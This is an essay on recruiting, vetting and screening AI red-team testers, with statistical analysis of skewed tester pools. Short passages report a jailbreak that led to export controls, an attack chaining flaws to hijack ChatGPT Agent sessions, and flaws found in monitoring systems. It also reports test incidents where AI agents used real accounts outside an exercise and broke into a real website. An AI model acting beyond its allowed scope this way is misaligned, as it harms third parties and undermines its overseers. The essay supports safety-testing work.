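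Under the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, set high enough to cover the cost of measuring. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the researchers also tied the auditors' pay to the accuracy of their readings.

The engineers also rechecked a random sample of the ordinary audits to find out how honest they were. In 29% of cases, the auditor had reported a reading below the legal limit when the true reading was above it. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would attract less attention than a very high reading but be more believable than a very low one. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

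Ordinary auditors' readings averaged 0.30 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) below the engineers' readings. The new system raised auditors' readings by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations relative to the engineers', closing at least half of the gap. The factories responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts.

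Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these auditors' reports under the two systems and still found the improvement. The same people reported more honestly when the factory no longer chose and paid them and somebody might check their readings, so the new system didn't work simply by bringing in more honest auditors.

The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year, but it doesn't come from random assignment. Extra scrutiny alone seems to have achieved less. A companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), describes a separate test in which the regulator increased its own inspections from about two a year to about four.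 Inspectors cited the factories for more violations, but a preliminary analysis found no significant fall in pollution.

### How far the result applies to red teaming

Developers hire red teamers to find faults, whereas a factory hires an auditor because the law requires it to, and wants a clean report. A tester who never finds faults is unlikely to get much more work, so depending on the developer may encourage jailbreak hunters to try harder. If this dependence distorts their reports, it will probably lead them to exaggerate minor faults, which the developer's staff can correct by examining the attacks.

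Expert probing is closer to the pollution audits. A specialist's rating helps decide whether the model is released, and the developer may publish it as evidence that the release was responsible, so a low rating is convenient for the developer in the same way that a low pollution reading is convenient for a plant. If a developer published every rating and the level at which it would delay a release, outsiders could look for a cluster of ratings just below that level, as Duflo and colleagues did with the pollution readings.

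Checking the ratings would be harder, though. The engineers in Gujarat could measure how much pollution came from the same chimney. A second virologist can only give another opinion on how much a model would help a novice, and the two may disagree even if neither has a conflict of interest. A developer could still get second opinions on a random fifth of the ratings from people it did not plan to hire again. If the first group's ratings were consistently lower than theirs, the hope of more work would be one possible explanation.

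Random assignment would also be difficult in small fields. Duflo and colleagues could assign any qualified auditor to a factory, but a developer may know of only a handful of people who can judge a particular kind of virus research. Another difference is that the pollution reports went to a regulator that could fine a factory or shut it down, while most red-teaming findings go to the developer that paid for them. However honest the tester is, the developer decides what to do about the findings and how much to publish.

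Individual testers may also have less at stake than the audit firms did. A tenured professor who tests models for ten hours a year risks little by annoying a developer. If the hope of future work does soften reports, it probably most affects testers with more to lose, such as contractors who live on platform work and young researchers who hope for a job in AI safety.

The result from auditors who worked under both systems suggests that vetting alone may not solve the problem. A developer could screen out every applicant with shares or a rival client and still get softened reports from the rest if its own staff decide whom to invite back. The developer could test this by randomly dividing equally qualified testers into two groups and giving both the same model and instructions. It would tell one group that the developer's product team will choose who returns, and the other that an outside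 body will. If the first group rated the model as less dangerous, the hope of another invitation would be the likely cause.

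## Nationality, location and trust screening

After checking a tester for conflicts of interest, a developer still has to decide whether it is safe, or even legal, to show them a dangerous model. Suppose two virologists with the same training want to test a model for an American developer. One is a Kenyan who works at a Boston hospital on an H-1B visa, which lets an American employer hire a foreign specialist. The other is an American who lives in Shanghai. The Kenyan can open a ChatGPT account but can't work through Mercor. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in Shanghai, but US export law doesn't count the American as foreign. Neither could join a classified test without a long investigation. None of these facts shows whether either virologist would misuse instructions for making a virus.

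The example involves four filters that people often run together under the name of vetting.

| Filter | Who imposes it | Whom it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Where a person lives | Developer or platform | Residents of countries where the developer doesn't offer its products, whatever their passport |
| Citizenship or work permission | Government, and companies that follow its export and immigration rules | Foreign nationals, including some who live and work legally in the United States |
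| Security clearance | Government | Most foreign nationals, and anyone without a sponsor |
| Judged trustworthiness | Developer or platform | People with no record, nobody to vouch for them or a worrying past |

### Where a person lives

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a list of countries where people may use their products. In 2025, neither list included mainland China or Russia. The lists are for customers, but they can also limit who becomes a tester. OpenAI requires applicants to its biology bounty to have an existing ChatGPT account, and someone who has always lived in an unsupported country has no legitimate way to open one.

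The account requirement filters people by where they were when they signed up, not by citizenship. A Russian virologist living in Berlin can open an account, but a German virologist living in Moscow would need to have opened one before he moved. The requirement is easy to meet for people in supported countries. It may also help OpenAI with vetting, because staff could check an existing account's history, although the bounty announcement doesn't mention any such check.

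Other organizations restrict participants by location more directly, as the US Department of Defense did for its bias bounty. Mercor's ban on VPNs also makes it harder for applicants to lie about where they work.

### Citizenship and permission to work

The listing that replaced one of Mercor's red-teaming jobs ends with a note that Mercor is "unable to support H1-B or STEM OPT candidates". STEM OPT lets foreign graduates of American universities in scientific and technical subjects work in the country for up to two extra years. Mercor gives no reason for the exclusion, but the likely reason is immigration law. Mercor takes people on as independent contractors, whereas H-1B workers can generally work only for an employer that has sponsored them, and STEM OPT requires an employer to supervise the graduate's training.

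The exclusion is probably unrelated to security, since a permanent resident from the same country could join. But it removes many foreign postdocs and recent graduates, who are among the people most likely to find $100 an hour attractive. A developer that recruits biologists through Mercor may therefore get a smaller share of young immigrants than it would find in an American laboratory.

Governments can also exclude people by citizenship, as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic to get a license before giving any "foreign person" access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties.

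According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it responded to a rule about foreigners by suspending access for everyone, including Americans. On June 26, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, "certain trusted partners" and those partners' foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. A freelance tester with a foreign passport who worked for neither Anthropic nor a trusted partner would apparently still have needed a license. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30.

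The order seems to have started with a jailbreak, in which researchers got past the safeguards to the models' cybersecurity abilities. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites public reports that an American company had told officials about the jailbreak. Anthropic objected that a narrow potential jailbreak didn't justify withdrawing a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. If governments respond to jailbreaks this way, one tester's discovery could leave many others without the access they need to find the next jailbreak.

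### Whether export rules cover unreleased models

Under US law, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can count as a "deemed export". If an engineer in Ohio shows controlled technical drawings to a visiting colleague from India, for example, the law treats this as an export to India. The rule doesn't apply to US citizens, permanent residents or refugees with protected status. For anyone else, whether a license is needed depends on the technology and on the person's country of citizenship or permanent residence.

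Whether this rule would stop the Kenyan virologist in Boston from testing an unreleased model depends on whether the developer would be exporting to her the model's weights, the information in its answers, or access to the model itself.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 requires a license to export the weights of the most advanced models, according to the US Government Accountability Office. The Trump administration chose not to enforce the rule, but the law firm Pillsbury advises exporters that it is still legally in effect. The rule should rarely affect testers, because they send prompts to the developer's servers and never receive the weights.

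The model's answers are a more serious problem. According to Homeland Security Newswire, they can count as controlled technology, and a chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber test before release could pass controlled information to the tester. If the model gave the Kenyan virologist information on the control list, the developer might have made a deemed export to Kenya. The developer would need a license before the test, but it runs the test to find out whether the model can produce such information. Published information is generally exempt, so the developer's lawyers would also have to work out whether each dangerous answer came from published sources.

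Lutnick's letter went further and treated access to a model as an export, whatever the model's answers contained. Mayer Brown's lawyers believe that Commerce had never before treated a model itself as the controlled item. The letter relied on a regulation about items that might reach foreign military intelligence services and on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. Commerce withdrew the controls after about two weeks, so the episode didn't settle whether the department has this power. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers but didn't mention access to models.

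The law on unreleased models is therefore unsettled. A cautious lawyer might advise a developer to use only citizens and permanent residents for its riskiest tests, even though no published rule clearly requires it. That would exclude many biologists at American universities. Homeland Security Newswire argues that the government should instead publish a clear framework for vetting foreigners according to risk. The article is mainly about employees, but the same framework could cover outside testers. The president had already told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies, in a memorandum issued a week before the letter, to offer AI companies help with personnel vetting.

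### Security clearance

A security clearance is a government's decision, after a background investigation, that someone may see classified information. In the United States, clearances generally go only to citizens, although agencies can grant limited access to foreigners with rare skills. An agency or contractor has to sponsor each applicant, which rules out most freelance testers whatever their nationality.

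Clearance matters most for nuclear weapons, because much of the important knowledge is secret. A physicist without a clearance can judge whether a model's answer about a warhead sounds plausible, but can't compare it with a real design. Since 2024, Anthropic has let the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains American warheads, test its Claude models for dangerous nuclear knowledge, including in a top-secret setting. The agency's specialists can compare answers with real designs, but they can't tell the public which answers were right.

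Biology is different because much of the dangerous knowledge is in journals available at any university library. OpenAI doesn't list a clearance among the requirements for its biology bounty. Requiring one would exclude foreign virologists and most academics, and the developer would gain little from the classified knowledge of those who remained. It might still gain some protection, since an investigator who spends months on a person's finances and foreign contacts learns more than a reviewer who reads an application.

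### Whom developers trust

For most outside testing, the developer decides whom to trust. In an update for the 2025 Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) called the members of its expert network "trusted external experts". OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), on an AI agent that uses a web browser, credits "vetted external red teamers". OpenAI did not explain in either passage what a person had to do to count as trusted or vetted.

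A developer can screen people by their publications, employer, past testing and criminal record, or by their answers to questions about ethics, which Anthropic reviewed with a model's help in 2024. An identity check can catch an impostor, but not someone with bad intentions who uses their real name. Without a common standard, one developer may reject a person another accepts.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also have trusted-access programs that vet customers before giving them advanced capabilities, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*. OpenAI writes in its GPT-5.6 system card that it plans to reserve the most sensitive cyber and biological capabilities for "trusted defenders". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested relying on the protocols drug companies already have for staff who handle dangerous biological material.

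A drug company knows much more about its staff than an AI developer could learn from a form. But if developers chose testers this way, they would leave out retired scientists, independent researchers and people at small laboratories that no developer has heard of. Many of those laboratories would probably be in poorer countries. Screening for trust can therefore change where a panel's members are based, even when nationality isn't a criterion.

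### Where the testers come from

OpenAI chose the GPT-4 testers for their research or experience in particular risks. It didn't say a nationality rule was the reason for their ties to English-speaking Western countries, such as the US, Canada and the UK. Removing every legal barrier would not have changed whom its staff thought of contacting.

OpenAI has since published two sets of figures on where testers came from.

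| Model | Testers | Countries | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | More than 50 | No count | No count |
| GPT-4o (2024) | More than 100 | "Geographic backgrounds" of 29 | 45 |
| Operator (2025) | No count | Located in 20 | Two dozen |

OpenAI counted different things for GPT-4o and Operator, so the fall from 29 countries to 20 doesn't show that the testers became less diverse. A Brazilian living in San Francisco could add Brazil to the GPT-4o figure, but would add only the United States to the Operator figure.

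Neither count shows how the testers were distributed across countries or languages. With 100 testers and 29 countries, 72 could come from the United States and one from each of the other 28. Similarly, one tester who speaks six languages could add six to the language count. Testers also may not have tested in every language they speak.

The *GPT-4o System Card* divides the testing into four phases, with 10 people in the first, 30 in the second and 65 in each of the last two. That makes 170 places for somewhat more than 100 people, so many must have taken part more than once. The first ten worked on early versions, before OpenAI had added the safeguards that later testers tried to break. OpenAI didn't report the testers' countries for each phase, so readers can't tell whether the most international group arrived early enough to influence which problems the company investigated.

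OpenAI still used the GPT-4o figures as its example of red teaming in a report for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The hours testers worked in each language would be more useful.

### Taking part and setting the questions

Even a detailed count would not show how much influence the testers had. A Kenyan who translates someone else's prompts into Kiswahili would add one country to the total, and so would a Kenyan who decides which frauds to test for. Adan and colleagues studied this difference in twelve African AI evaluation projects and three joint tests by national AI safety institutes. They looked at organizations, but individual testers can face the same division of work.

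For each project, Adan and colleagues asked who had design authority (the power to decide what to test and how to score it) and who had infrastructure authority (control of the computers, data, money and model access that the test needed). They then rated the African participants' independence as none, minimal, partial or high.

Only two projects rated high for independence, and in both, African teams held both kinds of authority. One was Sunbird AI in Uganda, which tested speech recognition with a grant that paid for about 20 hours of computing on advanced chips. The other was SAfriSenti in South Africa, which had no outside funding and relied on volunteers. Where Africans designed a test but depended on a provider's free credits to run it, their independence was partial at best. This result follows partly from the definitions, because Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat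 a test as part of independence.

Money was not always the obstacle to a larger role. Hospitals in five African countries contributed fetal ultrasound scans to a study led from Barcelona, and ten African clinicians and researchers received credit as co-authors for collecting them. None of the ten designed the study or analyzed the results, although the whole analysis ran on a single consumer graphics card.

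The joint tests involved ten institutes, most of them from rich countries. In a February 2025 exercise on languages, Singapore's institute ran the tests for all ten languages on its own platform and wrote the guide for judging the answers. Kenya's institute judged and analyzed the Kiswahili answers. It found, for example, that models sometimes gave part of a harmful set of instructions after a disclaimer. This work was useful, but it used categories of harm that Kenya had not set.

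Kenya did more in the next exercise, which tested AI agents in July 2025. Its researchers built new tasks and tools on fraud, phishing and impersonation. But according to the published reports, the lead institutes ran those tasks and scored the results. Of the four non-lead institutes that contributed substantially to the exercise's design, Kenya's was the only one with no record of running a model.

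The documents don't record Canada running a model in any of the three exercises either, so poverty alone doesn't explain this. They also don't show whether Canada or Kenya wanted a larger role, and some institutes may have agreed to specialize.

The arrangement may still have affected the quality of the results. In the agent test, automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The network has no Indian member, and Kenya had no control over the scoring tools. Adan and colleagues don't claim that this caused the errors, but the people most likely to notice them had the least power to change the tools.

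Testers in a developer's network are usually in a similar position to Kenya's researchers in the first of those exercises, because the developer's staff choose the subjects and write the instructions. Adan and colleagues recommend that every institute in a joint test lead at least one category of harm, including how to score it. A developer could do the same by letting some of its testers in Nairobi or Jakarta spend part of their hours on risks they choose themselves.

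### Does trust screening remove the best attackers?

Screening keeps hazardous knowledge away from people who might misuse it. The main objection is that it may also exclude the people who think most like attackers. Someone with a hacking conviction, an online pseudonym and no employer would do badly on most checks, but might know tricks that a professor would never try.

The account requirement could have this effect because OpenAI monitors ChatGPT for attempts to develop biological jailbreaks and can ban the people responsible. A self-taught attacker who practiced without permission may have lost the account she needs to apply for the bounty. OpenAI didn't say in its bounty announcement whether banned users can apply.

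Real attackers also differ from the testers in OpenAI's published descriptions. The Irish Times cites University of Cambridge research on militants of Boko Haram, an Islamist group based in Nigeria, who used ChatGPT, Claude and other AI tools for purposes including designing explosive devices. A panel of people with ties to Canada and the UK might not guess how a Nigerian militant would phrase a request, or in which language. The best substitute for the militant would probably be a Nigerian who knows the conflict well, and that person need not be a criminal. Screening by location or citizenship is more likely to exclude them than a careful character check.

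The security reply starts from how much harm one bad choice could do. A developer gains on average from admitting a tester if

$$V > qL.$$

Here $V$ is the value of what the tester is likely to find, $q$ is the chance they will misuse what they see, and $L$ is the extra harm the access would let them do. Suppose only one applicant in 10,000 would misuse a dangerous answer, but the harm would cost $1 billion. The average cost of admitting an applicant is then $100,000, twice OpenAI's top prize for a biological jailbreak. A developer can therefore have good reason to screen applicants even if it thinks nearly all of them are honest.

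The same calculation can also favor the unusual tester. Suppose she has a one in 1,000 chance of preventing a $1 billion disaster by finding a hole that everyone else would miss. Her work is then worth $1 million on average, ten times the expected harm. Both probabilities are invented, and no developer could estimate either with much confidence, but the dispute is largely about which is larger.

Whether to screen a tester depends more on the access they would get than on their character. If the model is already public, a malicious tester could use it anyway, so $L$ is close to zero and screening has little point. $L$ is greatest for an unreleased model without safeguards. It could therefore be reasonable to admit someone to a public jailbreak contest but not to a panel that uses such a model.

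Defenders of screening can also point out that professionals can imitate attackers, sometimes with better tools. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave testers at the UK AI Security Institute prototypes of its safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and access to its monitoring models' reasoning. It also turned off the system that bans accounts. The testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, including some failures that OpenAI thought would be much harder for a malicious user without this access to discover.

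A team at CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that the team first thought were useless to an attacker. By combining them with an attack on the AI itself, the team could take over a user's session about half of the time. This shows that skilled, persistent professionals can find serious flaws without needing a criminal past, but not that they find the same flaws as criminals. Someone who knows how a safeguard works may go straight to its weak points and never try the odd approaches of a person who is guessing.

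Credentials are also a poor guide to intentions. In 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve gas, on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people. The cult's chief chemist had studied organic chemistry as a postgraduate, so a reviewer who checked only his name, degree and field might have admitted him. The same check would have turned away a harmless teenager who was good at jailbreaking models.

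One compromise is to let unvetted people attack a harmless version of the target. A developer could train the same kind of safeguard to block all questions about baking, then pay anyone who got a full cake recipe out of the model. Vetted testers could then try the successful methods on the biology safeguard. Some methods would not carry over, because a trick that disguises a question about flour may not disguise one about a virus. But the developer would learn how unvetted attackers think without showing them anything dangerous.

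### OpenAI's partner controls after the 2026 incidents

In the summer of 2026, tests by two of OpenAI's partners went beyond their intended limits. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given AI agents internet access during a cybersecurity exercise, and some of the agents used real accounts and services outside the exercise. At Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber abilities, a configuration error connected a supposedly isolated test to the internet, and a model broke into a real website. Both partners were testing with reduced safeguards to measure what the models could do.

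Better trust screening would not obviously have prevented either incident. In its account of August 4, OpenAI (2026) blamed a combination of test settings, weak controls and more capable models, and didn't accuse any tester of bad faith. It promised to review how it identifies risky evaluations, agrees on their scope, and decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. The review would also cover isolation, credentials, monitoring, and when to stop a test. These are all controls on the test environment and include no new checks on the people involved.

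OpenAI was already controlling some visitors closely. Between July 21 and August 11, it let METR and Redwood Research, two safety nonprofits, each send one researcher to examine its internal monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and that the researchers used company devices that never left the building. The exercise began before OpenAI learned of either incident, so the incidents can't have prompted these precautions.

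By November, OpenAI had more say over who does the testing. It announced assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the research team. It can also choose which of its staff the assessors speak to. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, so its criticism should be read with some care, but much of the article is based on the organizations' own announcements. The article doesn't link the approval power to the summer's incidents.

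A developer with the power to approve an outside organization's researchers can exclude people who might leak its secrets, but also people who have criticized it. If it rejects someone privately, outsiders can't tell which reason applied. OpenAI could give the organization a written reason for each rejection and let it publish the number of rejections, which would reveal nothing about the people rejected.

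## The arithmetic of a skewed pool

Pay, secrecy and vetting all change who tests a model. The harm from a lopsided group of testers depends on whether the developer wants to find faults, where one success is enough, or to estimate a level, such as a model's average uplift for novices, where every answer affects the result.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish red teaming that serves as an "existence proof" of bad behavior from red teaming that produces a measurement. Confusing the two can badly mislead readers. They sent 160 prompts from an earlier study to a Llama 2 model, 50 times each and without any jailbreak, and got at least one answer judged harmful for 83% of the prompts. The earlier study had reported 31% for that model after sending each prompt once. The two studies also used different settings and judged answers differently,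 but a prompt is more likely to produce at least one harmful answer in 50 attempts than in one.

### The chance that every tester misses a fault

If tester $i$ has probability $p_i$ of finding a fault, that tester misses it with probability $1-p_i$. The chance that all $n$ testers miss it is

$$P(\text{miss}) = (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n).$$

A model might refuse to help with a fraud when the user writes in English, but help when the user mixes English with Hausa, a language of northern Nigeria and Niger. If each tester who speaks no Hausa has a 1% chance of finding this fault and each Hausa speaker has a 20% chance, a team of 50 with no Hausa speakers misses it with probability $0.99^{50}$, or 61%.

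| Testers without Hausa | Hausa speakers | Chance that all 50 miss the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 61% |
| 45 | 5 | 21% |
| 25 | 25 | 0.3% |

Replacing five of the 50 testers with Hausa speakers removes about two-thirds of the risk. The developer would need about 156 testers to do as well without any Hausa speakers.

Splitting the team evenly only slightly raises the chance of missing faults that the other members find more easily. If each Hausa speaker has a 0.01 probability of finding such a fault and everyone else has a 0.20 probability, moving from 45 others and 5 Hausa speakers to 25 of each raises the chance of missing it from 0.004% to 0.3%. The increase is small because 45 people with a good chance of finding the fault were far more than the developer needed.

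Team size matters too, which makes it hard to compare models by whether testers found a fault. If each tester has a 1% chance of finding the fault, 50 testers find it 39% of the time and 150 find it 78% of the time. A developer that triples its team could therefore make a new model look worse than an old one with the same weakness.

### When testers miss the same things

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if testers succeed or fail independently, which may not be true of testers who trained together or swap tips. In the extreme case, all 25 Hausa speakers try the same prompts and are no more useful than one. The evenly split team then misses the fault 62% of the time instead of 0.3%.

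Testers are likely to find some of the same vulnerabilities even if they don't know each other. *STAR* (2024), a paper on red-teaming methods, warns that testers with an open-ended task may drift towards familiar or easy vulnerabilities, and that paying for easily identified harms can strengthen this tendency. It adds that this clustering can be worse in a less diverse group, because attacks often reflect the attacker's own experience.

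A developer can also underestimate how many faults remain by multiplying an average miss rate. Suppose each tester has an even chance of finding any fault in the easier half of a model's faults, but no chance of finding any in the harder half. Each tester misses 75% of the faults on average. Ten testers would together miss about 50%, because none of them can find the harder half, but raising 0.75 to the tenth power gives only 6%.

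Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, proved that repeating one method always produces an error in this direction. If $\theta$ is the chance that the method misses a particular fault, two independent attempts miss it with probability $\theta^2$. Averaging over all the faults gives

$$E(\theta^2) - [E(\theta)]^2 = \operatorname{Var}(\theta) \geq 0.$$

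Multiplying the averages gives the right answer only if every fault is equally hard to find. Otherwise the answer is too optimistic, and the error grows as the faults vary more in difficulty.

Two different methods can avoid much of this problem if each tends to find what the other misses. Littlewood and colleagues illustrated this with an experiment on 88 computer science students. Half trained to find faults by reading code and half by running tests. They then checked two simulated railway signalling programs, each with eight planted faults. After exclusions, 27 code readers and 36 test runners remained. One fault was missed by 94% of the test runners but only 15% of the code readers, while another was missed by 28% of the test runners and 81% of the code readers.

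From these rates, Littlewood and colleagues calculated what share of faults different pairs of students would miss. Two code readers would miss 24.4%, two test runners 30.6%, and one of each 18.9%. Although the test runners were slightly worse on their own, a code reader would gain more from working with a test runner than with another code reader.

The experiment compared methods rather than kinds of people, and its results for pairs were calculated rather than observed. But the mathematics applies to any two groups that find different faults easy to detect. A developer with one excellent jailbreaker may therefore do better to hire a weaker one with different habits than a second excellent one who works the same way, though the weaker one may be too weak for the different habits to compensate. When two methods are equally effective individually, Littlewood and colleagues recommend dividing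 the effort between them as evenly as possible.

### How far a panel's average can be from the truth

Spreading effort across groups doesn't ensure a correct average. Suppose 20,000 specialists could judge how much a model would help someone grow a virus, and 100 of them join a developer's panel. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the gap between the panel's average rating and the average that all 20,000 would have given:

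$$\bar{G}_{\text{panel}} - \bar{G}_{\text{all}} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma.$$

The share of the population on the panel is $f$, here 0.005. The standard deviation $\sigma$ measures how widely the specialists' ratings vary. The correlation $\rho$, calculated across all 20,000 people, measures how strongly joining the panel is associated with giving a high rating. It is positive if people who would give high ratings are more likely to join, and zero if joining is unrelated to the rating.

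If $\rho$ is 0.05, the error is

$$0.05 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.995}{0.005}} \times \sigma \approx 0.7\sigma.$$

On a ten-point scale with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 2, the panel would be wrong by about 1.4 points, or $0.7\sigma$. A random sample of $n$ people has a typical error of about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, which equals $0.7\sigma$ when $n$ is about two. The 100 specialists' estimate is therefore about as accurate as one from two people drawn at random.

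A correlation of 0.05 is large for such a small panel. If the question is whether the model is dangerous, and the 20,000 specialists are evenly divided, Meng's limits imply that $\rho$ can't exceed 0.071, which it reaches when all 100 panel members answer yes. At 0.05, about 85 of them answer yes. For that to happen, specialists who think the model is dangerous would have to be almost six times as likely to join as those who don't.

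Even a milder skew makes the panel much less informative. If specialists who think the model is dangerous are only twice as likely to join as the others, they make up two-thirds of the panel instead of half. The correlation is then 0.024, and the 100 specialists are about as informative as nine people drawn at random.

Recruiting 400 people in the same way wouldn't help, because about two-thirds of them would still answer yes. The usual margin of error would shrink from 9 percentage points to 5, so the developer would become more confident in the wrong answer. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

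Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. A large survey had underestimated support for Donald Trump, and Meng estimated the correlation between supporting him and reporting it at about −0.005. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

A small random sample can therefore be more accurate than a large panel of volunteers. Twenty specialists drawn at random would typically give an error of $0.22\sigma$, compared with $0.33\sigma$ for the 100 volunteers with the milder skew. But the developer would have to persuade nearly all 20 to take part. If half refused and the refusers tended to be less worried, self-selection would skew this sample too.

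In a very small field, a developer could ask everyone. The statistics blog post *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) explains that a sample covering 99% of a population has almost no error, even if the selection was somewhat biased. If a field of 40 people is evenly divided on a question, a panel of 36 can be at most 56% in favor of either answer, which happens when the four people left out all hold the other view.

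A developer can't calculate $\rho$ from its panel's ratings, because everyone on the panel took part. Meng suggests using evidence from similar datasets to estimate a plausible range. A developer could also ask everyone who declines an invitation one question, such as how dangerous they expect the model to be, and compare the answers with what panel members expected before testing. Some people wouldn't reply, but the answers from those who did could still reveal a large difference.

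The formula also requires the recorded ratings to match what people really think. A tester who softens a rating in the hope of getting more work adds a separate error. The formula doesn't cover the worst result that any specialist in the population could have obtained. Meng describes the extension to maximums and minimums as an open problem, so the formula can't be used to estimate how many faults a team has missed.

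### Estimating what nobody has found

After an exercise, the developer has a list of the faults its testers found but doesn't know what they missed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no risks doesn't mean the risks are low, and that a red team's composition can significantly influence what it finds. Repeated reports of the same fault offer some evidence about what the testers missed.

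If testers send in 60 reports and 12 faults appear in only one report each, the Good–Turing estimate is

$$\frac{\text{faults reported once}}{\text{all reports}} = \frac{12}{60} = 20\%.$$

The chance that the next report describes a new fault is therefore about 20%. The testers are probably still discovering new faults if many have turned up only once, but once nearly every report repeats an earlier one, they have probably found most of what they are likely to find. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Alan Turing largely developed the idea while working to break the German Enigma code. I. J. Good published it in 1953.

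The estimate is a probability, not a count of the remaining faults. A 20% chance could come from one fault that many testers would hit or from hundreds of rare ones.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, use the same fraction to help a developer decide when software is ready for release. They point out that its meaning depends on who produced the reports. If the reports come from ordinary users, the fraction estimates the chance that the next user will meet an undiscovered bug. Earlier researchers applied it to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. In that case, it estimates the chance that the fuzzer's next input will reveal a new bug, which may have little to do with what users experience.

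The fraction of red-team reports that describe a fault reported only once estimates the chance that the next report from the same kind of tester will describe a new fault. Suppose the 50 testers who speak no Hausa send in 200 reports, and only two faults appear just once. The estimate is 1%, so hiring more people like them would probably waste money. But the first Hausa speaker to join might find something new within an hour. A developer could calculate the fraction separately for each group. If it is 2% for security researchers and 30% for doctors, the next places should probably go to doctors.

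The method also needs an accurate count of repeats. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas warn that public bug archives usually list a fault once, however many people encountered it. Every fault then appears to have been found only once, and the estimate is close to 100%. A bounty that pays only the first person to report a jailbreak would create the same problem, because later finders would have little reason to report it. Testers who copy jailbreaks they saw online would instead add repeats that make the search look more complete than it is.

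Even with perfect records, the estimate can be far off when there are few reports. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) states a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz that holds however common or rare the different faults are. With probability at least $1-\gamma$, the error after $N$ independent reports is no more than

$$\frac{1}{N} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{N}}.$$

At 95% confidence, 1,000 reports give a margin of 16 percentage points. The 85 reports that Anthropic analyzed from its 2024 bounty would give a margin of 56 points, which is almost useless. These margins are worst-case guarantees, so the actual error will usually be smaller.

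The fraction is an upper bound only on average, though Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call it an upper bound. When they simulated 25 reports on a program with 20 equally common bugs, the fraction averaged 29% and the true chance averaged 28%. The fraction was below the true chance in 47% of the simulations, so a cautious developer would add a margin before relying on it.

The estimate also treats all faults alike, whether they cause an embarrassing answer or help someone make a weapon. A 1% chance of a new fault might be acceptable for a bookshop's chatbot but not for a model that could help someone release a pathogen.

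### What quotas and reweighting can repair

A quota changes who does the testing by reserving places for a group. Reserving five places for Hausa speakers cuts the chance of missing the mixed-language fault from 61% to 21%. A quota meant to find faults doesn't need to match the group's share of the population. A developer might reasonably give 10% of its places to speakers of a language that only 1% of its users speak, if nobody else is likely to find faults in that language.

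The developer needs to apply the quota to the people who test, not just to those it invites. In Anthropic's 2024 bounty, about 45% of the people invited became active. If the same share of the 50 people in the Hausa example became active, inviting 5 Hausa speakers and 45 others would leave a 51% chance of missing the fault, rather than 21%. The developer could invite extra Hausa speakers or replace those who drop out.

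How well quotas work also depends on choosing the right characteristics. A developer might fill a quota for Nigeria with Nigerian engineers who all live in San Francisco and use the same jailbreaks as their colleagues. The team would be more diverse by nationality but would find much the same faults.

In reweighting, the developer counts some people's answers more heavily after the testing, so that each group has the influence it would have had on a representative panel. Say half of all virologists are senior, but a panel has 80 juniors and 20 seniors. If the juniors' average rating of a model's uplift is 6 and the seniors' is 3, the ordinary average is 5.4. Weighting the two groups equally lowers it to 4.5.

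This correction makes the average noisier, because each senior now counts as much as four juniors. If ratings vary equally within the two groups, the weighted average is about as precise as an ordinary average from 64 people. The correction is usually still worth making if the seniors who took part are typical of seniors in general.

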